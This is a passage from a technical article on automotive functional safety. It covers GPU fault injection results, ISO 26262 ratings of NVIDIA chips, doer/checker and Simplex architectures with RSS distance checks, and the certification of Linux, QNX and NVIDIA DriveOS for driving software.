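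A check for infinite and undefined values would therefore miss about 99 per cent of the corrupted values. It may catch a larger share of faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and detecting any one of them is enough. A check for unexpected zeros would be difficult to use, since many network layers normally produce zeros.

A driving program can also check whether its results are consistent over time. If a lorry 30 metres ahead disappears for one frame and then returns, the tracker can assume that it was there all along. But if a permanent fault hides the lorry in every frame, this check can't detect the fault.

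### Do driving networks mask most faults?

Some engineers argue that a car needs less protection than these measures provide, because neural networks tolerate small errors and the rest of the driving program corrects many others. Early experiments on whole driving programs support this. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into the processors running NVIDIA's and Baidu's driving software in simulation. Only 1.93 per cent of the single-bit faults silently changed a driving command, and none caused a safety hazard.

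According to Jha and colleagues, a brief error soon disappears because the car's software recalculates its commands many times a second. They add that sensor fusion and control smooth out sudden changes, and that in many scenes the car has enough room to recover.

The experiment found no hazards in 5,000 trials, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.06 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a GPU with 1,000 FIT of such faults, that would be at most 0.6 FIT, well within the ASIL D target. However, 7.35 per cent of the injections crashed or froze the system, which would be about 74 FIT on the same GPU. These visible failures were the greater threat in this experiment, and Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle them.

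In a guided search, by contrast, a statistical model picked out 561 of 98,400 possible corruptions of the software's outputs in less than four hours, and 460 of these caused hazards. In one case, another car cut in at motorway speed and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. The injected fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided. The hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes, so random tests could easily miss them. But the injected faults set whole outputs to extreme values, and the results don't show how often a real hardware fault would do that.

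In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on an embedded computer, a Jetson Xavier or Orin, connected to a simulator. They injected one, three or five bit-flip faults into perception, planning or control while the simulated car followed another vehicle, took a sharp bend or overtook. Perception faults generally did the least harm and control faults the most, because control directly sets the steering and speed.

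This is encouraging for GPU-based perception, since control needs little computing power and can run on a lockstep microcontroller. But the simulated car had to complete only three manoeuvres, so the tests provide little evidence about whether perception faults would make it fail to detect a pedestrian.

Both studies relied largely on single-bit flips, which are a poor model of how faults affect a GPU. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, fewer than 40 per cent of the corrupted but valid values had just one flipped bit. A single fault in some control circuits often corrupted 20 to 75 per cent of a multiprocessor's output.

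Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured how much this matters for object detection. In the neutron beam, 21 to 27 per cent of the silent errors in YOLOv3, a later version of the detector, changed what it detected. When they injected faults in software, a realistic mixture of faults produced up to 8.66 times as many critical errors as single-bit flips alone. They injected the faults only into images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, so the absolute rates may be too high. The comparison is more reliable because both kinds of fault were injected into the same images.

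The detector therefore masked about three-quarters of the silent errors, far below the 99 per cent coverage in the earlier illustration. If a GPU had 1,000 FIT of silent errors, 210 to 270 FIT would still change its detections. Tracking and planning would mask some of these changes if they lasted only one frame.

Lasting faults are more dangerous because recalculating doesn't remove them. A flipped bit in a network's stored weights stays until something corrects it or the program reloads the weights. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that a few carefully chosen flips in the weights, triggered at the worst moment, can make a driver-assistance system deviate dangerously. Such a combination is unlikely to occur by chance, but it shows that a network that tolerates average faults can still fail under the worst ones.

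### Safety levels of current chips

NVIDIA's older Xavier car chip came closer to ASIL D for random faults than its successor, Orin. Hicok's *NVIDIA Xavier Achieves Industry First with Expert Safety Assessment* reports that TÜV SÜD rated Xavier at ASIL C for random hardware integrity, while Orin meets only ASIL B. A February 2026 NVIDIA brief also gives ASIL B for the newer Thor chip, but it covers a robotics platform, so the assessment of the car version may differ. For systematic faults, NVIDIA claims ASIL D for all three chips or for the process behind them.

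NVIDIA nevertheless advertises Orin and Thor for "up to ISO 26262 ASIL-D use cases". The two claims are compatible because ISO 26262 allows sufficiently independent parts with lower ratings to meet an ASIL D requirement together. According to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*, a 2023 concept assessment by TÜV SÜD found that the Orin circuit board and the platform built on it met ASIL D requirements. The chip, unlike the board and platform, had also completed a product assessment.

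The Thor brief lists ECC for main memory, built-in self-tests, and monitors for temperature, voltage and clock speed. The chip also has a "functional safety island", a separate group of processors with its own memory, power supply and clocks. A microcontroller outside the chip adds more monitoring. The island and the microcontroller can respond when the GPU reports an error or stops sending its regular signal, but they are too small to repeat a large network's calculations.

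For functions that need ASIL D, NVIDIA's Xavier platform ran different algorithms on the processor cores, the GPU and two other accelerators, according to Alcaide and colleagues. If a GPU fault makes one network miss a pedestrian, a different network on another accelerator may still detect the person. But different networks also disagree when the hardware is working properly, for example about a distant shape in the rain. Unlike a lockstep core, the car therefore can't treat every disagreement as a hardware fault, and it needs rules for deciding which result to use.

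## Pairing a complex driver with a simple checker

When two large networks disagree, the car has to choose which output to use. A developer can instead pair the complex driving program with a small program that only checks whether the next command is safe. The traditional methods then need to cover only the checker and the fallback that takes over when the checker rejects a command.

### From Simplex to doer/checker

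Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the idea in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's Simplex architecture as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second. Foo adds, in slides on the paper with the same title, that dividing development effort between several versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more.

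*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, change or delete any. A single pass through the output then shows whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

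A steering command has no such simple test of correctness, so Simplex tests whether the simple controller could still recover if the car carried out the command. As *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes, the designer defines a set of safe states, which excludes collisions, and within it a smaller "recovery region" from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller can act freely inside the recovery region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary.

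The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its second controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

Sha lists three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must always run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. The first two conditions raise the driving computer's isolation and timing problems again, which is a good reason to put the simple part on a separate chip.

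Engineers working on self-driving cars usually call this a doer/checker architecture. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021) hold a US patent on one version, titled *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*.

### One control cycle

Suppose the planner produces a new trajectory ten times a second. Each cycle could run like this:

1. The planner, which uses the GPU, sends its trajectory to a checker on a lockstep microcontroller.
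2. The checker confirms that the trajectory arrived by its deadline and that the planner based it on recent sensor data.
3. It calculates where the car will be at the end of the cycle and tests whether the fallback could still prevent a collision from there.
4. If the trajectory passes, the checker forwards it to the steering and brakes. If it fails, the fallback takes control.

For example, suppose a car is moving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 25 metres ahead. The planner has failed to detect the lorry and commands the car to maintain its speed. The fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Following the planner's command for one cycle would leave 23.5 metres, which is enough room to stop, so the checker accepts it. In the next cycle, the same command would leave only 22 metres, so the checker rejects it and the fallback brakes.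 If the brakes respond at once, the car stops one metre short of the lorry.

The checker has to leave some margin for error, so it sometimes rejects safe commands. It might reject a command to enter an alley only slightly wider than the car. Designers may then be tempted to let the planner override the checker when the planner reports high confidence. But a faulty planner could also override the checker and cause a crash, so the planner would need the full safety rating after all.

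Relying on the planner to report its own failures causes a similar problem. A timer on the driving computer can keep sending an "alive" signal after most of the driving software has crashed. Engineers can look for such gaps by imagining a malicious planner that knows every detail of the car's design. If that planner could make the car crash, the checker is not sufficient.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

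ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between elements, a procedure called ASIL decomposition. Suppose the hazard analysis assigns ASIL D to the requirement that the car brake for an obstacle in its path. The developer can meet it with two ASIL B elements, such as a camera-based and a radar-based detector that can each trigger the brakes. Engineers label each of these B(D) to show the original rating. The developer can instead combine an ASIL D element with a QM element, which has no safety rating. In a doer/checker design, the planner can be the QM element and the checker the ASIL D element.

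Sha describes a similar arrangement in aviation, where an autopilot certified to the strictest level, A, takes steering commands from a flight guidance system too complex to certify above level C.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* gives two conditions for decomposition. Each element must meet the original requirement by itself, and the elements must be sufficiently independent. Engineers therefore have to look for anything that could disable both, such as a shared power supply, clock, sensor or software library. If both elements run on one chip, their independence also depends on the partitions between them.

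Having two teams write the same program separately is weak evidence that the versions are independent, because they are likely to contain the same errors, according to the same paper.

Decomposition also doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures. If two ASIL B elements together implement an ASIL D requirement, the pair must still meet the ASIL D targets.

### A safe following distance

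The checker needs rules that a small program can evaluate. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives RSS from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that RSS is more about breaking safety down into conditions that a program can check than about how to drive.

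For two cars in the same lane, RSS assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car may still be speeding up during its response time, and then brakes more gently than the front car. The smallest safe distance between them is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

where v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

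Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 5 and B is 8. The rear car covers 15.25 metres during its response time and reaches 31 metres a second. It then needs 96.1 metres to stop, for a total of 111.35. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is 55.1 metres, or about 1.8 seconds of travel. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

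| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 55 m |
| Response time of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5 | 42 m |
| Rear car brakes at 7 instead of 5 | 28 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 66 m |
| Front car is already stationary | 111 m |

If the distance becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than *B* or drive backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules, treating same-direction and oncoming traffic separately.

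RSS suits a small checker. It considers one other car at a time and applies the strictest of the resulting limits, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of cars. If the checker handles at most 100 cars, the distance check takes roughly 1,000 arithmetic operations in a loop of known length, and static analysis can easily bound the loop's running time.

The proof doesn't show that the chosen numbers are right. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary and would hold up traffic. If B is too low, a car ahead could brake harder than B, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

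### Where are the obstacles?

The formula also needs the distance and speed of the car ahead. If perception measures that car's speed as 30 metres a second when it is really 28, the checker allows a gap about 7 metres too short. If perception misses the car altogether, the checker has nothing to put in the formula and accepts the planner's command.

The main objection to this approach, as Jackson and colleagues point out, is that in a standard Simplex design only the controller has a simple counterpart. The checker still has to trust separate software to convert the raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. In a self-driving car, that software is harder to get right than the controller. It usually relies on large neural networks running on the GPU, which brings back the timing, hardware-fault and verification problems that the checker was supposed to avoid.

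The ASIL decomposition argument also fails, because an ASIL D checker that gets its list of obstacles from QM perception software can't meet the braking requirement by itself. An end-to-end driving model may not even produce a list of obstacles to check against.

The checker can't solve this by relying on the network's own confidence score. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. There are better ways to estimate their uncertainty, but one method the paper describes runs the network 128 times for each input. If each run took 10 milliseconds, a single estimate would take 1.28 seconds.

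Jackson and colleagues argue that giving the checker its own simple perception system can't work in a conventional design either. They want a checker to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when needed) and sensitive (it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions), but they believe it can have only two of these properties at once.

For example, a lidar-based checker that brakes for a few nearby reflections will stop the car for snowflakes, but one that brakes only when a tenth of all reflections are close may miss a motorcycle. Distinguishing snow from motorcycles takes more complex software, which is harder to verify. Automatic emergency braking avoids false alarms with fairly simple radar checks, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. An RSS checker that uses the car's full perception system can avoid false alarms and still detect real hazards, but engineers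 probably can't verify it.

### Detecting obstacles by geometry

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue that a checker needs to know much less than a driver. It doesn't have to tell a pedestrian from a post, because the car must avoid both. It can safely underestimate the distance to an obstacle, but not overestimate it. In one of four fatal crashes they reviewed, the perception system ignored a pedestrian after changing the pedestrian's classification. In the other three, the systems failed to detect a truck, a trailer and a crash barrier, respectively.

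The design keeps Apollo as the driving program and adds a checker that processes lidar data separately with an older geometric method, Depth Clustering. This method measures the slope of the line between reflections from neighbouring beams, one above the other. The line is nearly level on a flat road but turns upwards at an obstacle, so the method marks an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10 degrees. When two successive beams hit an upright surface, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more. This proves that the method detects such a surface, at least with noise-free measurements on flat ground, while no comparable proof exists for a large perception network.

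The checker compares the obstacles it detects with Apollo's and brakes if Apollo has missed one that the car could hit. It ignores Apollo's extra detections because they don't put the car at risk of a collision. In measurements on a Jetson Xavier, Depth Clustering took about 40 milliseconds on one processor core, without using the GPU. Bansal and colleagues leave worst-case timing to other research.

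From the distance at which the method always detects an obstacle of a given height, they derive a maximum safe speed:

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

Here b is the car's braking, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulation, b is 7.5 metres per second squared, L is 0.01 seconds and D is about 21 metres, which gives a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. Raising the delay to 0.04 seconds would lower the limit only to about 17.5 metres per second, but keeping the original delay and reducing the braking to 5 metres per second squared would lower it to about 14.5.

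Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle. When Apollo failed to report the vehicle, the checker did as well below the speed limit as an ideal case in which the car braked from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions than the ideal case.

They also tested the detection method on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, the automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle the method had split into several parts, so they concluded that the method had missed none. However, the labels come from successive frames, so the same vehicle can be counted many times, and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

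The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away. It also depends on the weather. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the simulated lidar, which has a range of 100 metres, this would lower the speed limit to about 12 metres a second in haze and below 4 in dense fog. A lidar checker also can't detect that a traffic light is red or predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

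### Making the planner supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose a "certified control" design that leaves the difficult perception work to the driving program. With each command, the program must send a certificate containing evidence for the checker to examine. To continue straight ahead, it selects lidar points that show a clear path. The lidar signs its data digitally, so the program can leave points out but can't invent them.

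Each lidar point shows that nothing blocked the beam before that point. The checker tests whether all the selected points lie beyond the car's stopping distance and whether they cover the lane without large gaps. If they do, the lane can't contain an obstacle both taller and wider than the permitted gaps. The main program can use any method to filter out snow. If it filters out a real obstacle by mistake, it leaves a gap in the points and the checker rejects the command.

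The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted a clear path through the confetti. When they made the main program ignore the cables, the checker stopped the car.

The checker had 32 lines of code and the main program's part had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. All but 98 of those lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much code the developers had to write. Still, the checker was small enough for the researchers to prove its code correct by hand. For arrays of up to 100 points, they also used an automatic prover to confirm that a valid certificate rules out obstacles above the set size.

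A certificate based on shape can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and a tall but very thin object can fit between the points. The design also stops the car whenever a bug prevents the main program from assembling good evidence, even on an empty road.

Both designs show that a small checker can find many stationary obstacles without relying on a neural network, so the objection is too strong if taken to mean that every checker needs complex perception. It remains convincing for dangers that can only be detected by recognising what something is or predicting what it will do.

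### False alarms and the need to keep driving

Like missed deadlines, even rare false alarms add up. If a checker runs ten times a second and brakes without cause in one check out of a million, each car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this would happen about 360 times a day.

The checker could wait for two detections in a row, but that adds a tenth of a second to its response time. In the RSS example, going from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds increases the safe distance from 55 to 59 metres. Adding sensors can also make false alarms more frequent. *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (Driving Vision News) reports Mobileye's point that a car that brakes whenever any of its three sensors triggers braking will brake unnecessarily three times as often.

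Stopping in the lane after a correct alarm can also be dangerous, because the vehicle behind may hit the car. ISO 26262 mostly assumes that switching a function off makes it safe, but that isn't true of steering in a driverless car.

A self-driving car therefore has to be what Steiner's *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* calls "fail-operational". After a single failure, such a system must keep working long enough to hand over to a human driver or bring the car to a safe state (Schorn, 2021). A checker alone can't do this, because it only blocks commands. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes an architecture proposed by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, which has four parts: a primary driving system, a monitoring system, a fallback system, and a decision system.

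The fallback is the hardest of these parts to keep simple. The safer the place the car has to reach, the more the fallback resembles a second self-driving system. A program that brakes in a straight line can be very small, but a car in the third lane of a motorway has to cross two lanes to reach the hard shoulder, so its fallback needs to find the lane markings and judge gaps between moving vehicles. The fallback also needs sensors, power, steering and brakes that still work after the fault.

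### How Mobileye and NVIDIA divide the work

Mobileye has openly adopted that conclusion in a design it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback are both self-driving systems that can produce a trajectory. The Guardian checks whether the Primary's trajectory is safe and feasible, and if it isn't, the car follows the Fallback's instead. For a simple decision, such as whether to brake, this works like a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar. Mobileye also uses the scheme for decisions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs, on which three systems might never agree exactly.

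According to a theorem in Mobileye's slides, if each system in this design fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined error is of the order of ε². For example, if each system fails in one decision out of 10,000, at least two fail together in about three decisions out of 100 million. But if 1 per cent of the Primary's failures came from conditions that also make the Guardian fail, such as heavy rain, the combined system would fail about once in a million decisions, more than 30 times as often.

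Safety in Mobileye's design comes from the independence of its three systems, which can all be complex, whereas Simplex relies on a part simple enough to verify. Engineers have to demonstrate the systems' independence largely with driving data, because static analysis of the code can't show that two sensors fail in the same weather.

Mobileye's safety methodology also separates perception from driving decisions. One perception subsystem uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar. RSS governs the driving decisions and is meant to prevent any that would cause an accident. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) also requires the complete system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do.

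NVIDIA describes its own arrangement more loosely. In March 2025, it announced Halos, a safety programme that covers its car chips, software and development tools and includes an "algorithmic safety layer". NVIDIA says it uses several different methods and types of sensor for each major driving function. A driver-assistance system returns control to the driver when a failure is detected, but the system in a more automated car must keep operating until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a safe stop.

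NVIDIA's report doesn't explain how small the safety layer is or whether it can work without the GPU, so it is hard to tell how closely the layer resembles Sha's simple controller. Neither that report nor Mobileye's methodology gives the number of collisions these arrangements have prevented on the road.

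## Operating systems, hypervisors and pre-certified platforms

A checker is useful only if the program it checks can't corrupt its memory or take its processor time. Putting the checker on a separate chip gives strong protection but adds cost. Carmakers increasingly want to run driving software, safety functions and entertainment on one system-on-chip, which ISO 26262 allows if carmakers show freedom from interference. Otherwise, all the programs have to meet the highest ASIL among them, so a music player sharing a chip with an ASIL D brake function would also have to be developed to ASIL D.

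### Memory, time and messages

A program can interfere with a more critical one by overwriting its memory, delaying it, or sending it late or corrupted messages.

The usual defence against one program corrupting another's memory is a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks each access by a processor core against a table of the memory the current program may use. If the music player tries to write into the brake program's memory, the MMU blocks the write and alerts the operating system. GPUs and other devices can reach memory without going through a core, so the chip needs a second unit to check their accesses. Both units depend on the software that fills in their tables, because a mistake in those tables can give any program access to any memory.

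A real-time operating system controls when each task runs on a core. In Erika, which several car suppliers use, tasks have fixed priorities, and engineers list every task and timer in a configuration file before compiling the program. A hypervisor works one level lower and divides the chip into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. It can reserve a core for one virtual machine, so programs in the others never compete for it.

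Arm's *Apply ISO 26262 and ASIL levels* notes that critical control logic can also run on a separate safety processor, or safety island, like the one on NVIDIA's Thor.

| Tool | Memory | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | Blocks forbidden accesses | No control | Limits who can write to a shared area |
| Real-time operating system | Sets up the memory protection | Orders tasks on each core | Delivers messages between tasks |
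| Hypervisor | Separates whole operating systems | Reserves cores or time slices | Limits each channel to chosen virtual machines |
| Separate safety processor | Can have its own memory | Has its own cores | Still depends on data from the main system |

Schedulers and reserved cores don't prevent delays in shared caches and main memory. Those delays require other measures, such as bandwidth limits. None of the four tools checks whether a message's content is correct. A counter, a time stamp and a checksum let the receiver detect missing, old or damaged messages. But a planner can send a dangerous trajectory with a valid checksum, so the receiver also has to check the trajectory itself.

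### Apollo's controller on a real-time system

*A Multi-Domain Software Architecture for Safe and Secure Autonomous Driving* (Belluardo, Stevanato and colleagues) divides version 5.0 of Apollo between two operating systems, Linux and Erika. Perception, prediction, localization and planning stay on Linux because they need GPU drivers or other complex software, or are unsuitable for certification. Erika runs the control component, the link to the car's internal network (the CAN bus), and Guardian, which stops the car after a failure. Guardian brakes hard if the ultrasonic sensors have failed or detect an obstacle, and otherwise stops gently. The researchers also want a fallback controller on Erika that could work from simple sensors such as radar without relying on Linux, but Apollo doesn't have one yet.

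The prototype moved only the control component, which calculates driving commands every 10 milliseconds. The researchers had no car, so they tested it with a driving simulator on a second computer. Apollo doesn't use its CAN bus component or Guardian in simulation.

The two sides communicate through one megabyte of shared memory. Three areas hold the latest trajectory, position estimate and vehicle status for Erika, and a fourth holds the command that Erika sends back. On Linux, a "bridge" program replaces the old control component and copies each message into shared memory as soon as it arrives. Copying only every 10 milliseconds could delay a message by up to that long. A separate thread constantly checks for new commands from Erika and forwards them.

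Moving even this one component was difficult. One of its libraries relied on a Linux threading library that Erika doesn't have. The component also reads its settings from files, but Erika normally has no file system, so the researchers built a small one into the program. The compiled component took up about 6 megabytes, more than 20 times the size of any application component in Denzinger and colleagues' motion controller. With a component this large, Erika couldn't start until the researchers had rearranged its memory. A real-time operating system can schedule a large component predictably, but someone still has to bound the component's execution time.

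To measure the added delay, Belluardo and colleagues ran the standard and divided versions for 15 minutes each. They timed each type of message from its arrival at the control component, or the bridge, to a finished command. The two versions had very similar distributions of delays. The charts' scales extend to 400 milliseconds for trajectories, 250 for vehicle status and 160 for position estimates, but the results include no worst-case bound. The results suggest that the division adds little delay in normal operation, but 15 minutes is too short to say much about rare delays.

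The prototype also doesn't protect Erika from Linux. It uses KVM, a hypervisor that is part of Linux, so Linux controls the hardware and schedules Erika's virtual processor as one of its own threads. If Linux crashes, Erika stops too, and if Linux runs that thread late, Erika's tasks are late. The prototype uses KVM because it was convenient for a demonstration, but a production version would need a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware, beneath both operating systems.

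### The dispute over Linux

Driving software depends on Linux because many device drivers, libraries and development tools already work with it. The safety objection is to its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and has access to everything else.

NVIDIA (2025) reported at the Automotive Linux Summit that version 6.5 of the Linux kernel has 36.78 million lines of code and that the kernel undergoes about nine changes an hour, or 78,000 a year. Its developers didn't start from formal requirements or a documented architecture, so an assessor can't follow the usual V-model from requirements to tests.

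A product typically uses only 5 to 10 per cent of the kernel's code. NVIDIA roughly estimates that an engineer can qualify 1,500 lines a year by traditional methods. At that rate, qualifying 5 per cent of the kernel to ASIL B would take 1,226 engineers one year and cost about $300 million. During that year, about 3,900 changes would affect the part under review if changes were spread evenly over the code.

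Some parts of an operating system are much easier to qualify than others. A function that copies memory has no internal state, so engineers can check that each input gives the right output. A scheduler's next decision depends on what it has done before, which creates far more cases than anyone can test.

The kernel's structure makes errors more dangerous. A faulty driver runs with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel, so it can overwrite a critical program's memory or the scheduler's data. The MMU doesn't normally prevent this, because all kernel code has the same memory access.

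PREEMPT_RT, a real-time variant of Linux that Apollo uses, keeps scheduling delays below a millisecond in most cases. This may be enough for perception if a watchdog catches the longer delays, but a brake controller needs a maximum delay that is never exceeded.

### Three ways to use Linux in a safety system

NVIDIA groups existing efforts to use Linux in safety-critical systems into three approaches. Engineers can qualify a small part of Linux by traditional methods, which still takes a great deal of work. They can leave Linux as it is and add an external monitor, which has to be closely matched to the software it monitors. Or they can analyse one complete product, but much of that analysis won't apply to the next product.

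NVIDIA's proposal, Linux for Safety, combines monitoring with changes to the kernel. It divides the kernel's memory into pools for different ASILs, and code can write only to memory at its own level or below. For example, a network driver with no safety rating could no longer overwrite ASIL B scheduling data, because the MMU would block the write. A thread switches to the higher level to run a safety-related function, then switches back. After start-up, the kernel rejects further requests for safety-rated memory, much as traditional controllers reserve all their memory in advance.

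To protect timing, independent watchdogs check that critical programs, threads and interrupts keep working. The extra pools use more memory, and switching between levels takes processor time. Engineers can reduce the switching, but they then have to do more safety analysis.

TÜV SÜD reviewed the concept and found it "in principle" able to meet ASIL B. At the time of the talk, NVIDIA had not yet done a central analysis meant to show that the monitors cover everything they should, and TÜV SÜD still had to verify that the safety measures work. The review therefore supports the concept but doesn't certify a finished version of Linux.

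NVIDIA also announced that it had joined ELISA, a Linux Foundation project that aims to make Linux usable in safety-critical systems. NVIDIA plans to contribute safety expertise and help develop shared tools, such as fault injection and static analysis. Shared tools could spread some of the cost across companies, but each product still needs its own safety argument. Red Hat and Elektrobit offer automotive versions of Linux aimed at ASIL B.

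These efforts weaken the claim that Linux can never be part of a safety system. They do so mostly by limiting the damage Linux can cause and detecting its failures, so the objection to a line-by-line safety argument for the whole kernel still applies.

### Certified microkernels

A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions in the kernel and runs drivers and file systems as ordinary programs, each in its own protected memory. This leaves an assessor far less privileged code to examine. If a camera driver fails, the system can restart it while the kernel keeps running.

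QNX, a division of BlackBerry, sells the best-known pre-certified operating system for cars. It launched version 8.0 of its OS for Safety on 20 August 2025 (QNX, 2025). According to the company's product brief, TÜV Rheinland certified this version to ASIL D. The certificate covers basic services such as scheduling, memory isolation and communication between programs. QNX lists a lower rating, ASIL B, for its safety file system and for the C++17 headers and templates, although it says the headers and templates could reach ASIL D.

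QNX (2026) followed in March with version 8.0 of its safety hypervisor, engineered to ASIL D. It is meant to stop faults in one virtual machine from affecting the operating system or other critical functions. A carmaker could therefore run Linux for perception beside a critical program on QNX, with the hypervisor beneath both, an arrangement the Apollo prototype lacked.

Developers already choose QNX for complete self-driving systems. AutoTechInsight's *Momenta and Xheart select QNX OS for Safety for autonomous driving platform* describes a package that combines Momenta's driving software, Xheart's X7 chip and QNX's operating system.

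QNX's marketing overstates the benefit of pre-certification when it says customers can move a design to a different chip without recertifying the operating system components. That may be right for the operating system's code, but the execution times of the customer's programs depend on the new chip's caches, memory and interconnect. QNX's priority-based scheduler, which the company describes as providing isolation in time, can't by itself prevent the shared-cache delays that Bechtel and Yun measured.

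### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 allows suppliers to certify an operating system before the car is designed, as a "safety element out of context" (SEooC). The supplier assumes what the future system will require, develops the component to meet those requirements, and documents the assumptions. The carmaker then has to confirm that those assumptions hold in its own car.

An operating system may work exactly as certified and still be unsuitable for a particular car. Suppose the supplier assumes that its customers can tolerate 50 milliseconds before the system detects a frozen program, but a carmaker plans to use it for a function that must respond before the car has travelled one metre. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers a metre in 36 milliseconds, so the system could detect the fault too late. The carmaker could add a faster watchdog, ask the supplier for different evidence,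 or lower the car's maximum speed while the function is active.

Some assumptions restrict how the customer uses the component. QNX, for example, supplies a safety manual with rules and recommendations derived from a hazard analysis. If a carmaker breaks one of these rules, it needs further evidence to rely on the certificate for the affected function.

QNX's web page says that customers need to certify only the parts of the system they build, which is true in that they don't have to repeat the operating system's certification. But the product brief states that a manufacturer takes "full ownership" of how its device behaves, even when it uses a supplier's components. The carmaker therefore still has to show that its own programs and the operating system work safely together.

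### What assessors have examined at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's DriveOS combines a hypervisor with a guest operating system and software for the GPU. According to the version 7 documentation, *Virtualization Concepts*, the guest can be QNX or Linux, but not both together. A carmaker that wants to divide its software as in the Apollo design would therefore have to run the critical part elsewhere, such as on an external microcontroller.

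TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's DRIVE OS 5.2 to ASIL B, according to Burke's *Safe Travels*. That version included CUDA libraries and TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks. By May 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the later DriveOS 6.0 as certified to ASIL D.

 The table lists the main results that NVIDIA and its assessors have published:

| Item | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | TÜV SÜD | ASIL B |
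| DriveOS 6.0 | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D |
| Hypervisor in DriveOS 6.0.9.3.1, on Orin | SGS Brightsight | Security level EAL4+ |
| Linux for Safety | TÜV SÜD | Concept suitable "in principle" for ASIL B |
| DRIVE AV driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against UN safety requirements for complex electronics |

The Orin chip is itself a safety element out of context, according to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*, a post on a robotics forum. A carmaker that uses it with DriveOS therefore has to confirm two sets of assumptions.

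The most detailed public documents concern the hypervisor's security. According to *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026), the evaluators repeated all of NVIDIA's tests, spent three weeks on their own penetration tests, and found no exploitable vulnerabilities. The certificate applies only to version 6.0.9.3.1.

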